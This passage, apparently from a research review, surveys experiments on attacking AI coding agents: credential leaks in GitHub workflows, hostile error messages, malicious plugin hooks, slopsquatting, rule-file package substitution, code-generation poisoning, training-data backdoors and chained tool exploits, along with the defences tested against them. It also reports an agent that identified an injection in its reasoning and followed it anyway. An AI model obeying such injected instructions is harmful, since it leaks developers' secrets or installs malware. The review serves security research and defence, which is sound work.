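One attack succeeded because the workflow's ordinary step for downloading the repository also stores an access credential in the project's settings, where the agent can read it. Sandbox and network restrictions had blocked three simpler attempts to obtain a credential. Isbarov and colleagues argue that a simulated environment can miss both the details that enable attacks and those that block them. They checked this with three existing benchmarks that simulate an agent's tools, none of which was designed for this setting. Of 69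 attack channels, 14 worked in the live workflows. AgentDojo, the best of the three at detecting attacks, missed ten of the 14 and wrongly predicted success for eight of the other 55. The other two benchmarks predicted failure every time. Because most attacks fail, they agreed with the live result more often than AgentDojo did, in 79.7 per cent of cases compared with 73.9 per cent.

The study covers only workflows that start without a maintainer's approval. It also changed the trigger in Google's workflow so that pull requests from outside the project could reach the repository's secrets, so that result is less representative of the configuration Google supplies. A GitHub search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. These figures show how widely developers use the tools, but many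 of the workflows may have safer settings.

There is less evidence on hostile issues. IssueTrojanBench places malicious instructions in issues and related files. Vaughan (2026), summarising it on a personal blog, reports that attacks asking an agent to install a disguised package succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time, and that the main protection was the model's refusal rather than the harness. This second-hand figure deserves less weight than the GitHub experiments. Another benchmark, TrojanBench, uses complete repositories derived from real projects and sets tasks based on their issues and commit history. According to *Trojan Horse (2026)*, the tasks never mention the planted material, so the agent has to come across it during normal work.

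### Error messages from a hostile service

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker plants text and waits for an agent to find it. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls a live service that the agent has to use. Suppose one team's agent is debugging a program that connects to another team's web service. A test fails, and the service returns an error message that blames a missing setting and recommends a repair. The repair sends a key from the developer's machine to the attacker. The service is entitled to report its own errors, but it has no authority over the other team's files. By following the recommendation, the agent uses its own access to do what the service has no authority to do, much like the confused deputy in Hardy's story.

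The researchers built the same small to-do application in Python, Go, Java and Rust and tried ten attacks on five models. The attacks included stealing credentials, installing an untrusted package and deleting the agent's history. They ran each combination 15 times, for 3,000 trials. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the specified action, not if it only printed or described a command. Stolen credentials, which were all fake, had to reach a test server the researchers controlled.

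The attacks succeeded in 2,845 trials, or 94.8 per cent. Success rates ranged from 86.3 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini to 99.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-coder and Codestral-2508 in between. Anthropic and Google have since released newer generations of models, and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6. All these trials used mini-swe-agent, a simple research harness that ran without human intervention.

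A second experiment tested whether the location of the text matters. The team put the same words in a project document, a log file or the service's error response, and made sure that the model read them each time. GPT-5.4-mini carried out the attack in 8.9 per cent of trials when the text was in the document, 35.6 per cent when it was in the log file and 93.3 per cent when it was in the error response. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2, 57.8 and 97.8 per cent. An agent that ignores an instruction in a document may therefore follow it in an error message. The wording may explain part of the difference, because the published examples sound like messages from a failing test, and an attacker targeting a document would probably write something different.

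Attacks succeeded less often against commercial harnesses, but still in more than half of trials. On the Python application, they succeeded in 61.3 per cent of trials against Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, down from 84.7 per cent with the research harness. Against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded in 58.7 per cent, down from 98.0 per cent. These figures are averages across different attacks. Deleting the agent's history worked every time in both products, while changing file permissions and adding a login key never worked.

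The researchers then reworded three of the least successful attacks, replacing explicit commands with more general descriptions of the repair. Success rates rose to between 33.3 and 73.3 per cent. Some of the protection had therefore depended on the request's wording, and the original success rates of zero were poor evidence that the agents would refuse the action itself.

Because the service stays active, it can also repeat its instructions or change them in response to what the agent does. In one attack, agents were instructed to retry a failed test up to 100 times. Successful runs used 491 to 4,755 times as many tokens as the normal task, though they would have stopped sooner if the research harness had limited the number of steps.

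### Hooks that arrive in an update

A plugin can supply lifecycle hooks, for example to format a file each time the agent edits it. In *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine what happens if an update adds a hostile hook to a previously harmless plugin. In their demonstration with Claude Code, the harness loaded three new hooks under the plugin's existing name without notifying the user or asking them to confirm each one.

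Their framework, HookPry, ran 40 attack cases on 25 combinations of harness and model, which makes 1,000 runs. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A run counted as successful only if all the external checks for that case confirmed the intended effect. There were 770 successes and 34 partial results, which received no credit. The rates for the seven harnesses were:

| Harness | Success rate |
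|---|---|
| Hermes | 92.5% |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% |
| OpenCode | 90.6% |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% |
| Codex CLI | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% |

The success rate varied little between models, as expected, since the harness starts the command. In Codex CLI it was the same with every model tested, and in Claude Code the standard deviation between models was 2.5 percentage points. In most unsuccessful runs, the hook never fired. When it did, restrictions in the environment could still stop the attack from completing. Attacks that needed a continuing connection to the attacker succeeded in only 41.7 per cent of runs on average across the harnesses, partly because of network restrictions and other isolation measures.

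The 77 per cent overall rate applies only when the user has already installed the plugin and received the update. It doesn't measure how many users an attacker could persuade to install one. The publisher of a popular plugin already has considerable power over its users' machines, but the missing confirmation lets the publisher add new commands without the user deciding again.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

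Anthropic reported a much lower rate in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier rather than the user reviews each proposed tool call, and other checks scan tool results for injected instructions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm.

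Trajectory Labs ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each, using Claude Code 2.1.205 and OpenAI's Codex 0.144.5. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm outside a test, such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, 42 attempts (5.83 per cent) succeeded.

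The evaluation offers little evidence about how much auto mode contributes. Without permission checks, an average of 0.09 per cent of attacks on the Claude models succeeded. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts. If auto mode made no difference, there would still be about a one in four chance of both successes falling in the unprotected runs. The very low rate therefore comes mainly from how these models respond to this set of attacks.

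The attacks had also been optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and were used unchanged on every model in the comparison. This makes the comparison fair, but fixed attacks are easier to withstand than those of an attacker who can practise on the system under test. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, later claimed an 80 per cent success rate for a different attack on Opus 5 in auto mode, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Both products in the comparison used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review and Anthropic has released Opus 5.5, so the comparison does not cover either company's newest product.

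### What a zero can rule out

A true success rate above zero can easily produce no successes in a limited test. If each attempt has the same probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing none in 720 is (1 − *p*)^720. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^720 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) ≈ 0.42 per cent.

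The test is compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 240. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer.

But ten runs of the same scenario are not independent, because a model that recognises the trick once will probably recognise it again. If all ten runs of each scenario have the same outcome, the repeats add no information, and there are only 72 independent observations. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or about 4.1 per cent. The GitHub experiments, in which repeated runs had identical outcomes, show that this can happen.

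Between these two cases, the effective number of attempts is roughly

720 / (1 + 9*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. The 9 is the number of additional runs per scenario. If *r* is 0.5, there are about 131 effective attempts and the upper bound is about 2.3 per cent. A test without a single success can't reveal what *r* is.

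The bound of 0.42 per cent applies to the average rate on these particular 72 scenarios. For new scenarios of the same kind, a cautious bound is closer to 4 per cent. Neither bound applies to a different kind of attack or to an attacker who adapts to the defence. Small experiments leave far more uncertainty. In the tool-description study, a frequent result was no successes in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 26 per cent.

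### Repeated attempts

A low rate per attempt may give little protection if the attacker can keep trying. With a 1 per cent chance of success each time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

An attacker who can post 100 issues, or send the same message to 100 users, is in roughly this position. The calculation again assumes that attempts are independent, which can be far from true. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, a model since replaced, succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rate as 33.6 per cent for ten attempts and 63 per cent for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been 38 and 99 per cent. Some targets were probably easy and gave way early, while others resisted repeated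 attempts.

Gray Swan's results for Opus 5 are considerably better. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes an attack success rate of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15, compared with 20.0 per cent within 15 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests used a different set of attacks from the 720 attempts, so the nonzero rates do not contradict the absence of successes in those attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a third test, which found no successes in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 2.3 per cent.

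The same model can also resist attacks in one setting and be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, another model that has since been replaced, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking turned on and no safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6 per cent of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, 57.1 per cent had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

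### Why the rates differ

Each experiment gives the attacker a different starting position and its own definition of success.

| Study | What the attacker controls | What counts as success | How the attack was prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A rule file in the project | The assistant executes the malicious commands | A fixed set of 314 payloads |
| Xie and colleagues | A tool server connected to the agent | A hostile command runs | By hand, after extracting the agent's instructions |
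| Isbarov and colleagues | A pull request | A change or leak in a live repository, or a misled review | For each scenario, with some revision after failures |
| Fu and colleagues | A service that the agent is testing | The agent completes the specified action | Fixed at first, then reworded for three attacks |
| Li and colleagues | An update to an installed plugin | All external checks confirm the effect | Adapted to each harness |
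| Anthropic | Content that the agent reads through its tools | An irreversible harmful action | Optimised against an older model |

Counting attempted commands gives higher figures than counting completed attacks, because a sandbox may stop a command after the model has agreed to run it. HookPry's hooks fired in about 82 per cent of runs, but only 77 per cent produced the full effect. For attacks that needed a continuing connection to the attacker, the mechanism started in 55.4 per cent of cases, but the success rate was 14 percentage points lower.

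An attacker's freedom to adapt can matter more than the difference between two models. Rewording one attack on Codex raised its success rate from 13.3 to 73.3 per cent with the same model, task and goal. A fixed set of attacks is useful for comparing versions of a product, but it becomes less informative as vendors learn to recognise the examples, because real attackers can easily change their wording.

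Permissions have a similarly large effect. In the Trajectory Labs evaluation, the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 5.83 to 19.03 per cent when the testers switched Codex from Auto-review to Full Access. The rate with loosened permissions is relevant even for a product whose default is stricter, because many people loosen them. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks.

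## Experiments that plant flaws and packages in generated code

In most of the experiments on coding agents, the agent ran a hostile command, which a permission check or a sandbox could in principle have stopped. An attacker can avoid the need for such a command by influencing the program the agent writes. The developer receives code that appears to do its job, and the harm comes when someone runs it, installs its dependencies or deploys it. The attacker can influence the code through a web page the agent reads, a package registry, a rule file or the model's training data.

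### Correct examples that lead to flawed code

Coding assistants often search the web when the model can't answer a question alone. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Go and colleagues, 2025) describes HACKODE, an attack that works through the answers these searches find, even though the code the attacker publishes has no flaws.

1. The attacker finds an unanswered question on a site such as Stack Overflow and writes a correct solution.
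2. The attacker picks a small change that would make the code exploitable. In the paper's main example, the solution copies data into a buffer of exactly the right size, and the flawed version copies one number too many. If the buffer has room for 256 four-byte numbers, the flawed version writes 1,028 bytes into a space of 1,024.
3. On the attacker's own computer, a program searches for a short string that makes an open model write the flawed version after reading the correct one. The string goes into a code comment, so it doesn't affect how the published solution runs.
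4. The attacker posts the solution. An assistant that retrieves it passes the comment to its model along with the code, and the model reproduces the solution with the flaw added.

The search needs access to a model's weights, because it calculates how changing each token of the string would affect the probability of the flawed code. Attackers don't know how a given assistant words its prompts, so the search first finds a string that works with one fixed prompt and then refines it on random combinations of questions, instructions and templates. The finished strings averaged 33 tokens, about 3 per cent of the model's input.

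Zeng and colleagues tried the attack on 35 questions and four open models. It succeeded in 84.29 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 77.14 per cent for Llama2-7b to 94.29 per cent for CodeLlama-7b. These models date from 2023 and early 2024 and have 7 to 15 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger models in current commercial assistants. The strings worked 57.97 per cent of the time with prompts that were not used in the search.

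The researchers also attacked a working application, an assistant built on the open-source ChatChat project. They put the doctored solutions on local web pages to avoid spreading them. The attack succeeded 82.14 per cent of the time with Mistral-7b and 69.70 per cent with CodeLlama-7b, an average of 75.92 per cent. Those rates equal 23 of 28 and 23 of 33, where 28 and 33 are the numbers of strings that had already worked on each model. The team therefore seems to have left out the questions where the attack had failed earlier. Out of all 35 questions, the success rate would be about 66 per cent for both models.

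### Package names that models invent

Most programs rely on packages that developers download from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish there, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. This makes it easy to exploit package hallucinations, the nonexistent packages that models sometimes recommend. An attacker asks one or more models many programming questions, collects the made-up package names from the answers and publishes malicious packages under those names. The attacker then waits for a model to repeat one of the names to a developer or coding agent that installs the package.

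Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after typosquatting, in which attackers register common misspellings of real package names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) puts the cost of a large search for names at about $1,160 in model fees.

The first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist is now mainly of historical interest. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

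Churilov put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries that November.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
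| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate by one measure and the best by the other, because it refused nearly a third of the questions and refusals contain no package names. The best of the five models has about the same rate as the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo at 3.59 per cent, so two years of progress in programming ability have barely changed the lowest rate. The clear improvement is in DeepSeek V3.2, an open model whose rate is now within the range of the commercial models. The questions have been public since January 2025, and the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates look too low.

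Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7 per cent of the Python packages they named did not exist. For one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the figure was 48 per cent. Retrieving relevant information before the model answered cut the average to 11.5 per cent, while another method raised it to 32.3 per cent.

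These rates depend on how researchers count. A Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, programs that use PyYAML contain `import yaml`. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted many such lines as errors and gave rates of 4.62 to 6.10 per cent. Correcting this and some smaller problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. In the study of eight models, failing to exclude modules that come with Python would have added 7.6 percentage points.

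### How useful an invented name is to an attacker

An attacker benefits from registering an invented package name only if models produce it again for other people. In the 2024 data, 81 per cent of the invented names were each produced by only one model. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used questions from real chatbot conversations and found that newer models invented fewer packages, mostly with names that appeared only once. Churilov, however, found 104 names that all five models invented. An attacker who registered one of these could reach users of four companies' models.

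Registry rules block some of the 104 names. Four are in an npm namespace that belongs to an existing organisation, so outsiders can't use them. The PyPI security team reviewed an earlier version of the list and found that PyPI's rules left 41 of the Python names open to registration.

A file of names that all five models invented was public by mistake for six months, which let Churilov also check whether attackers would exploit such a list. If they did, the published names should have been registered more often than comparable unpublished ones. In the main comparison, none of 87 published names were registered, while 2 of 101 unpublished names were. With groups this small, the comparison could detect only a large effect, such as a rise from 1 to 10 per cent.

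Over the same six months, someone registered 25 of all 2,282 invented names, or about 1 per cent. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were evidently harmless, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware, although the registries had already removed those packages.

### Rule files that replace a real package

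A slopsquatter has to wait for a model to invent a package name that the slopsquatter has registered. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that doesn't depend on this mistake. The attacker publishes a malicious package that behaves like a well-known one but contains hidden code. The attacker also adds an instruction to an ordinary rule file, telling the model to use the malicious package in place of the well-known one, and shares the file on a public site. Despite the paper's title, the model is following an instruction rather than inventing a package. Other rule-file attacks also rely on the model following instructions, but they trigger commands directly, whereas here the hostile action is one line in a program the user wanted.

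The attacker knows nothing about the victim's agent, model or task. To find effective wording, the team's program, PackHallu, has a language model repeatedly rewrite the instruction, tests each version on a stand-in agent and keeps the most successful. The program scores the agent's whole record of work, so it credits a version even if the agent considers the malicious package but doesn't use it in the final code. The researchers optimised the wording for the numerical library NumPy and reused it for other packages by changing the names.

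They hosted harmless imitations of ten Python packages on a local copy of PyPI and tested eight agent frameworks and 13 models, with confirmation prompts turned off for all the agents. They measured success with two rates. The import rate is the share of tasks in which the agent's code imported the wrong package, out of those where it would normally have used the right one. The execution rate also requires the code to run and trigger the hidden behaviour.

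In tests on the open-source agent OpenHands with five open models, PackHallu had an average import rate of 79.29 per cent and an average execution rate of 67.68 per cent. The attacker had practised on the same agent and model that the victim used. TAP, an existing method that also refines its wording automatically, had an average import rate of about 45 per cent across the same tests, so PackHallu's rate was less than twice as high. TAP is a better comparison than the simple handwritten attack the paper uses, which scored 14.99 per cent.

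The more realistic test used wording optimised on OpenHands against other products. The ranges below cover five target packages.

| Agent | Model | Import rate | Execution rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31–59% | 31–58% |
| Cursor | Automatic selection | 69–98% | 66–98% |
| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | 81–96% | 79–93% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75–94% | 29–63% |

The tasks behind these figures asked the agent to write a single file from scratch. When agents had to restructure existing projects, the import rate fell to 18.6 per cent (eight of 43 tasks) and the execution rate to 16.3 per cent (seven of 43). With so few tasks, the true import rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 33 per cent. Wang and colleagues think the surrounding code dilutes the injected instruction. Existing projects also import the real package, which may steer the agent back to it. Much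 professional programming involves changing existing code, and these lower rates may be the better guide to that work.

The results for NumPy need extra caution because the paper reports two different import rates for OpenHands with the model Qwen3-Coder-30B. One table gives 81.82 per cent and another gives 24.68 per cent, and the paper does not explain the difference.

In 87 NumPy tasks, the attack on Claude Code succeeded 27 times and failed 60 times. In three of the successes, the model identified the instruction as an attack in its reasoning and followed it anyway. Among the failures, the model refused 16 times and ignored the instruction 11 times. In the other 33, it wrote the malicious import, ran the program, got an error because the package wasn't installed, and went back to the real NumPy. The agent had therefore accepted the substitution in 60 tasks, counting the 27 successes and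 these 33 failures. Those 33 attacks failed only because the agent tried the import before installing the package.

Wang and colleagues also gave five prompt-injection detectors 100 ordinary rule files and 100 with an injected instruction.

| Detector | Malicious files missed | Ordinary files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
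| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |

Detectors look for instructions in places that should contain only data, but a rule file consists of instructions. Even PIShield, which has the best balance, would be hard to use. If one in 100 downloaded rule files were malicious, only about one in 15 of its alarms would be correct.

### Poisoned training examples

An attacker can also try to influence the model itself. Code-completion models learn from public repositories, and anyone can publish a repository. The attacker uploads files in which insecure code appears beside a certain phrase or context, called the trigger, along with similar files that contain secure code and no trigger. After a developer trains a model on these files, the model suggests the insecure code when a programmer's file contains the trigger and completes code normally otherwise.

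Early poisoned files were easy to filter out because analysis tools could find the insecure code in them. TrojanPuzzle (Aghakhani and colleagues, 2023) avoids detection by leaving the suspicious part of the code out of every poisoned file. Each file has a different random word in both the trigger and the code, so the model learns to copy a word from the trigger into the code. The trigger in the victim's file contains the missing word, which the model copies to complete the insecure line. CodeBreaker (Yan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the insecure code in the training files but uses GPT-4 to rewrite it so that analysis tools no longer detect the weakness.

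Both experiments gave further training to existing models, which were small even at the time, on data that already contained poisoned files. They don't show that an attacker could get enough files past a large developer's filtering. A 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. About 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on far more clean text. A bigger training set may therefore offer less protection than developers had assumed. But that backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and getting a model to insert a subtle, working vulnerability is harder.

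### What tests, dependency checks and reviews can catch

None of these studies measured how many planted flaws an ordinary development process would stop, so this has to be inferred from how each attack works.

Tests are a weak defence against the flaws that HACKODE plants. Five of its 35 target flaws are infinite loops, which a test would probably expose. Another nine are faulty input checks, which go unnoticed if the tests use only valid input. Writing one number past the end of a buffer often has no visible effect unless the testers use a tool that monitors memory. Static analysis can find some of these errors, but Zeng and colleagues warn that its many false alarms may lead developers to overlook real errors. CodeBreaker's poisoned code was designed to evade static analysis tools.

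A failed test can reveal a missing package only until an attacker registers the package's name. Until then, the program stops with an error and the developer notices. Once the name is registered, the installation succeeds, and the package can run code during installation, before any test begins. A substitute that imitates the original package would also pass most tests.

An attacker can defeat a check that a package exists by publishing one under that name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names produced by small local models already existed on PyPI as low-quality squats or lookalikes. The same weakness affects defences that use the registry to decide which names are genuine. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), for example, trains a model to stop producing names that are missing from PyPI. According to Churilov, the paper acknowledges that the method would treat an invented name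 as valid if an attacker registered it first. *PackMonitor* (2026) monitors package names as the model writes them, but it would also need a list that excludes malicious packages.

*Importing Phantoms* (2025) uses a stricter definition, which also counts a package as hallucinated if someone first registered it after the model's training data ended, since the model could not have learned about it. A tool that applied this rule would be a better check because it would flag a newly registered malicious package, though it would also flag legitimate new ones. An approved list of dependencies that the agent cannot edit would block both invented and substituted names.

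Code review is most promising against package attacks, because a new dependency is a visible change to one line. An unfamiliar substitute for NumPy should stand out. Invented names are harder to spot, since 54 of Churilov's 104 shared names differ from a real package by a single character. Review may also come too late if an agent has already installed the package on the developer's machine. Against HACKODE and poisoned training data, the reviewer has to notice a flaw that looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

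### Signs of use outside the laboratory

Package hallucination has come closest to real exploitation. The researcher Lanyado published a harmless package under the hallucinated name huggingface-cli, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the security company Aikido. Alibaba had copied the installation command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

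Invented names can also spread without an attacker. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes react-codeshift, an npm package that did not exist until he registered it in January 2026 to keep it from attackers. By then, 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for agents to install it. People had copied and translated the instructions without checking the name, which probably began as a mix of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The empty package soon received downloads, some from agents following the instructions. In both cases an attacker could have reached real machines, although a download count doesn't show how many people would have been harmed.

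There is much less evidence of a successful malicious campaign. The malware that Churilov found shows that someone registered an invented name with hostile intent, but not that they got the name from a model or that anyone installed the package. A podcast from OpenSourceMalware cites Events Channel, an npm package with 168,000 downloads, as an example of attackers exploiting an invented name. The podcast's summary doesn't say how the presenters know that a model invented the name, or how many of the downloads followed a model's suggestion.

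The evidence for the other attacks is still experimental. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 news report about a cryptocurrency user who lost money after an AI system referred to malicious material online, but that case did not involve a correct example with a hidden trigger. Flaws planted through HACKODE or training data would also be hard to attribute because they would look like common bugs. Investigators who found one in a deployed program would need the assistant's prompts and sources to tell whether an attacker had put it there.

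## Experiments that chain legitimate tools and agents

Tools that are harmless individually can do harm in combination, so an agent can leak passwords even when a developer has checked every tool it uses and found no malicious package or planted flaw. ChainFuzzer searched existing applications for harmful sequences of tools. Other researchers have built test environments to measure how often an agent completes such a sequence.

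### Two tools and a scratch file

*Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) begins with two ordinary developer tools. The first checks configuration files for errors and writes a report to a temporary folder. It has to read the file containing the project's passwords and keys, but it has no network access. The second reads a summary from disk and posts it to a team's web address. It can use the network but has no permission to read the password file.

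Suppose an agent runs the first tool and then gives its report to the second. If the report contains the passwords, the second tool sends them to a stranger. Neither tool could both read the passwords and send them out by itself. Each stayed within its permissions, and a reviewer who examined either one alone would have had no reason to reject it.

Tools can also pass data through environment variables (named values that a program passes to the programs it starts) or through the model's context, where the harness puts each tool's output. The tools never call each other, and only the model's choice of what to do next connects them.

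### 360 harmful tasks and 200 ordinary ones

The benchmark contains 360 harmful tasks and 200 ordinary ones. The 280 core harmful tasks cover eight kinds of harm, with 35 for each. In another 30, the agent encounters a prompt injection, and in 30 more it changes a test or build file that does damage later when an automated build runs. In the last 20, one agent plans the work and another carries it out. The ordinary tasks are 100 developer jobs and 100 investigations of faults in a cloud application.

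The ordinary developer tasks use the same 32 tools as the harmful ones. For example, one tool posts test results to a chat channel in an ordinary task and database passwords in a harmful one. A defence therefore can't score well just by banning certain tools. A program compared the files before and after each run, and local servers checked for marked test secrets, to determine whether an attack had succeeded. These checks are more reliable than asking a language model to judge.

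Without a defence, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 72.9 per cent of the attacks, Gemini 3.7 Flash 79.4 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 84.5 per cent. These rates cover 354 tasks, because limits on the model service interrupted the other six. The paper's separate results for Gemini 3.5 Flash add up to 265 successes, but its overall rate is based on 258. The six omitted tasks can't fully explain this difference of seven, but it changes the rate by at most about two percentage points.

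Shah and Kathrotia call the increase from one version to the next a scaling law, but three versions from one model family are too few to establish one. Both authors also list addresses at Google, which makes the models. The upward trend is still plausible, because Xie and colleagues saw a similar rise with a newer Claude model.

The success rate depended strongly on the kind of harm. The table gives Gemini 3.5 Flash's results on the core tasks with no defence, with a simple text filter on commands, and with CompGuard, the defence Shah and Kathrotia developed.

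| Harm | No defence | Text filter | CompGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending out credentials | 94.3% | 94.3% | 2.9% |
| Installing a script that Git runs automatically | 97.1% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Running stored text as a shell command | 57.1% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Overwriting a database or settings | 94.3% | 88.6% | 0% |
| Adding steps to an automated build | 97.1% | 97.1% | 0% |
| Weakening encryption settings | 100% | 100% | 0% |
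| Granting extra database rights | 94.3% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Opening a hidden network tunnel | 5.7% | 5.7% | 0% |

Some of these chains start from an ordinary work request, such as a ticket that asks the agent to check the configuration, combine the results and post a summary. Most of the core tasks probably start this way, since the other ways of starting a chain have their own groups of tasks. If a stranger wrote the ticket, the agent has given that stranger the project's passwords, but if the developer wrote it, the agent has followed a careless request and no attacker was involved.

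The high rates for the core tasks therefore measure how readily an agent carries out a harmful plan it receives, not how easily an outsider could deliver one. Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 19 of 30 attacks (63.3 per cent) in the prompt injection tasks, which are closer to an outsider's position. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 46 to 78 per cent.

Five scanners examined the 32 tools one at a time and flagged none of them. They included a Cisco product, a review by two older language models, and Bandit and Semgrep, which search source code for dangerous patterns. This result was almost guaranteed, since the tools are individually harmless and any warning would have been a false alarm. But a clean result for each tool is no evidence that the tools are safe together.

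### CompGuard

CompGuard limits an agent to one tool's permissions at a time. Each tool declares in advance which files, network addresses and environment variables it needs. When the agent calls a tool, CompGuard grants only those permissions. When the tool finishes, CompGuard withdraws them and ends the process, so the next tool inherits nothing from it.

This would not stop the two-tool leak, because each tool uses only the permissions it needs. CompGuard therefore also tracks where each piece of data came from (its provenance), much like a taint tracker. It marks the first tool's report as derived from a secret and blocks the second tool from sending it. CompGuard marks individual settings rather than whole files, because a settings file may list a password next to a harmless port number. This reduced false alarms on developer tasks from 10 to 2 per cent.

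The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limits. A monitor that reads only tool names and arguments can detect that an agent started a script, but not what the script does. Every file or network request the script makes goes through the kernel, which can refuse it no matter how the command was worded.

The text filter in the table lacks this protection, and alone it reduced average attack success only from 79.6 to 66.9 per cent. For shell commands, success rose, which Shah and Kathrotia attribute to the model rewriting commands after the filter rejected them. The increase is weak evidence, however, because on the 30 tasks completed under both conditions, attacks succeeded 19 times with the filter and 17 times without it.

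CompGuard stopped every attack that reached a restricted operation, but in two runs it acted slightly late. In one, 18 bytes of a test secret reached a server on the same machine before CompGuard ended the process. In the other, a script altered a settings file in the project before CompGuard undid the change. Counting both runs as successful attacks gives an average attack success rate of 0.8 per cent.

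Agents solved 98 of the 100 developer tasks with CompGuard and 91 without it. The nine failures without it were runs that used up their 50 turns. CompGuard raised two false alarms, both over certificates whose random-looking text resembled a key. It raised none in 615 tool calls during the cloud investigations, but those tools could only read diagnostic information, so there was little to block. The checks added about 61 microseconds to each call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond.

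The results are very good, but Shah and Kathrotia tested their own defence on their own attacks. They ran the same tasks with and without CompGuard, so the comparison does not show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it. Someone also has to write an accurate declaration for every tool, which is easier for 32 known tools than for thousands in a public registry. The implementation works only on Linux. According to the paper, OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has adopted the one-tool-at-a-time permissions, so others should be able to test that part.

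### Risky pairs in a public registry

The tools in that benchmark were chosen to be harmful in combination. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, looked for similar combinations in ClawHub, a public registry of skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Their program, SkillReact, recorded what each of 1,520 skills could do, such as read files or contact the network, and checked for ten forbidden combinations of these capabilities.

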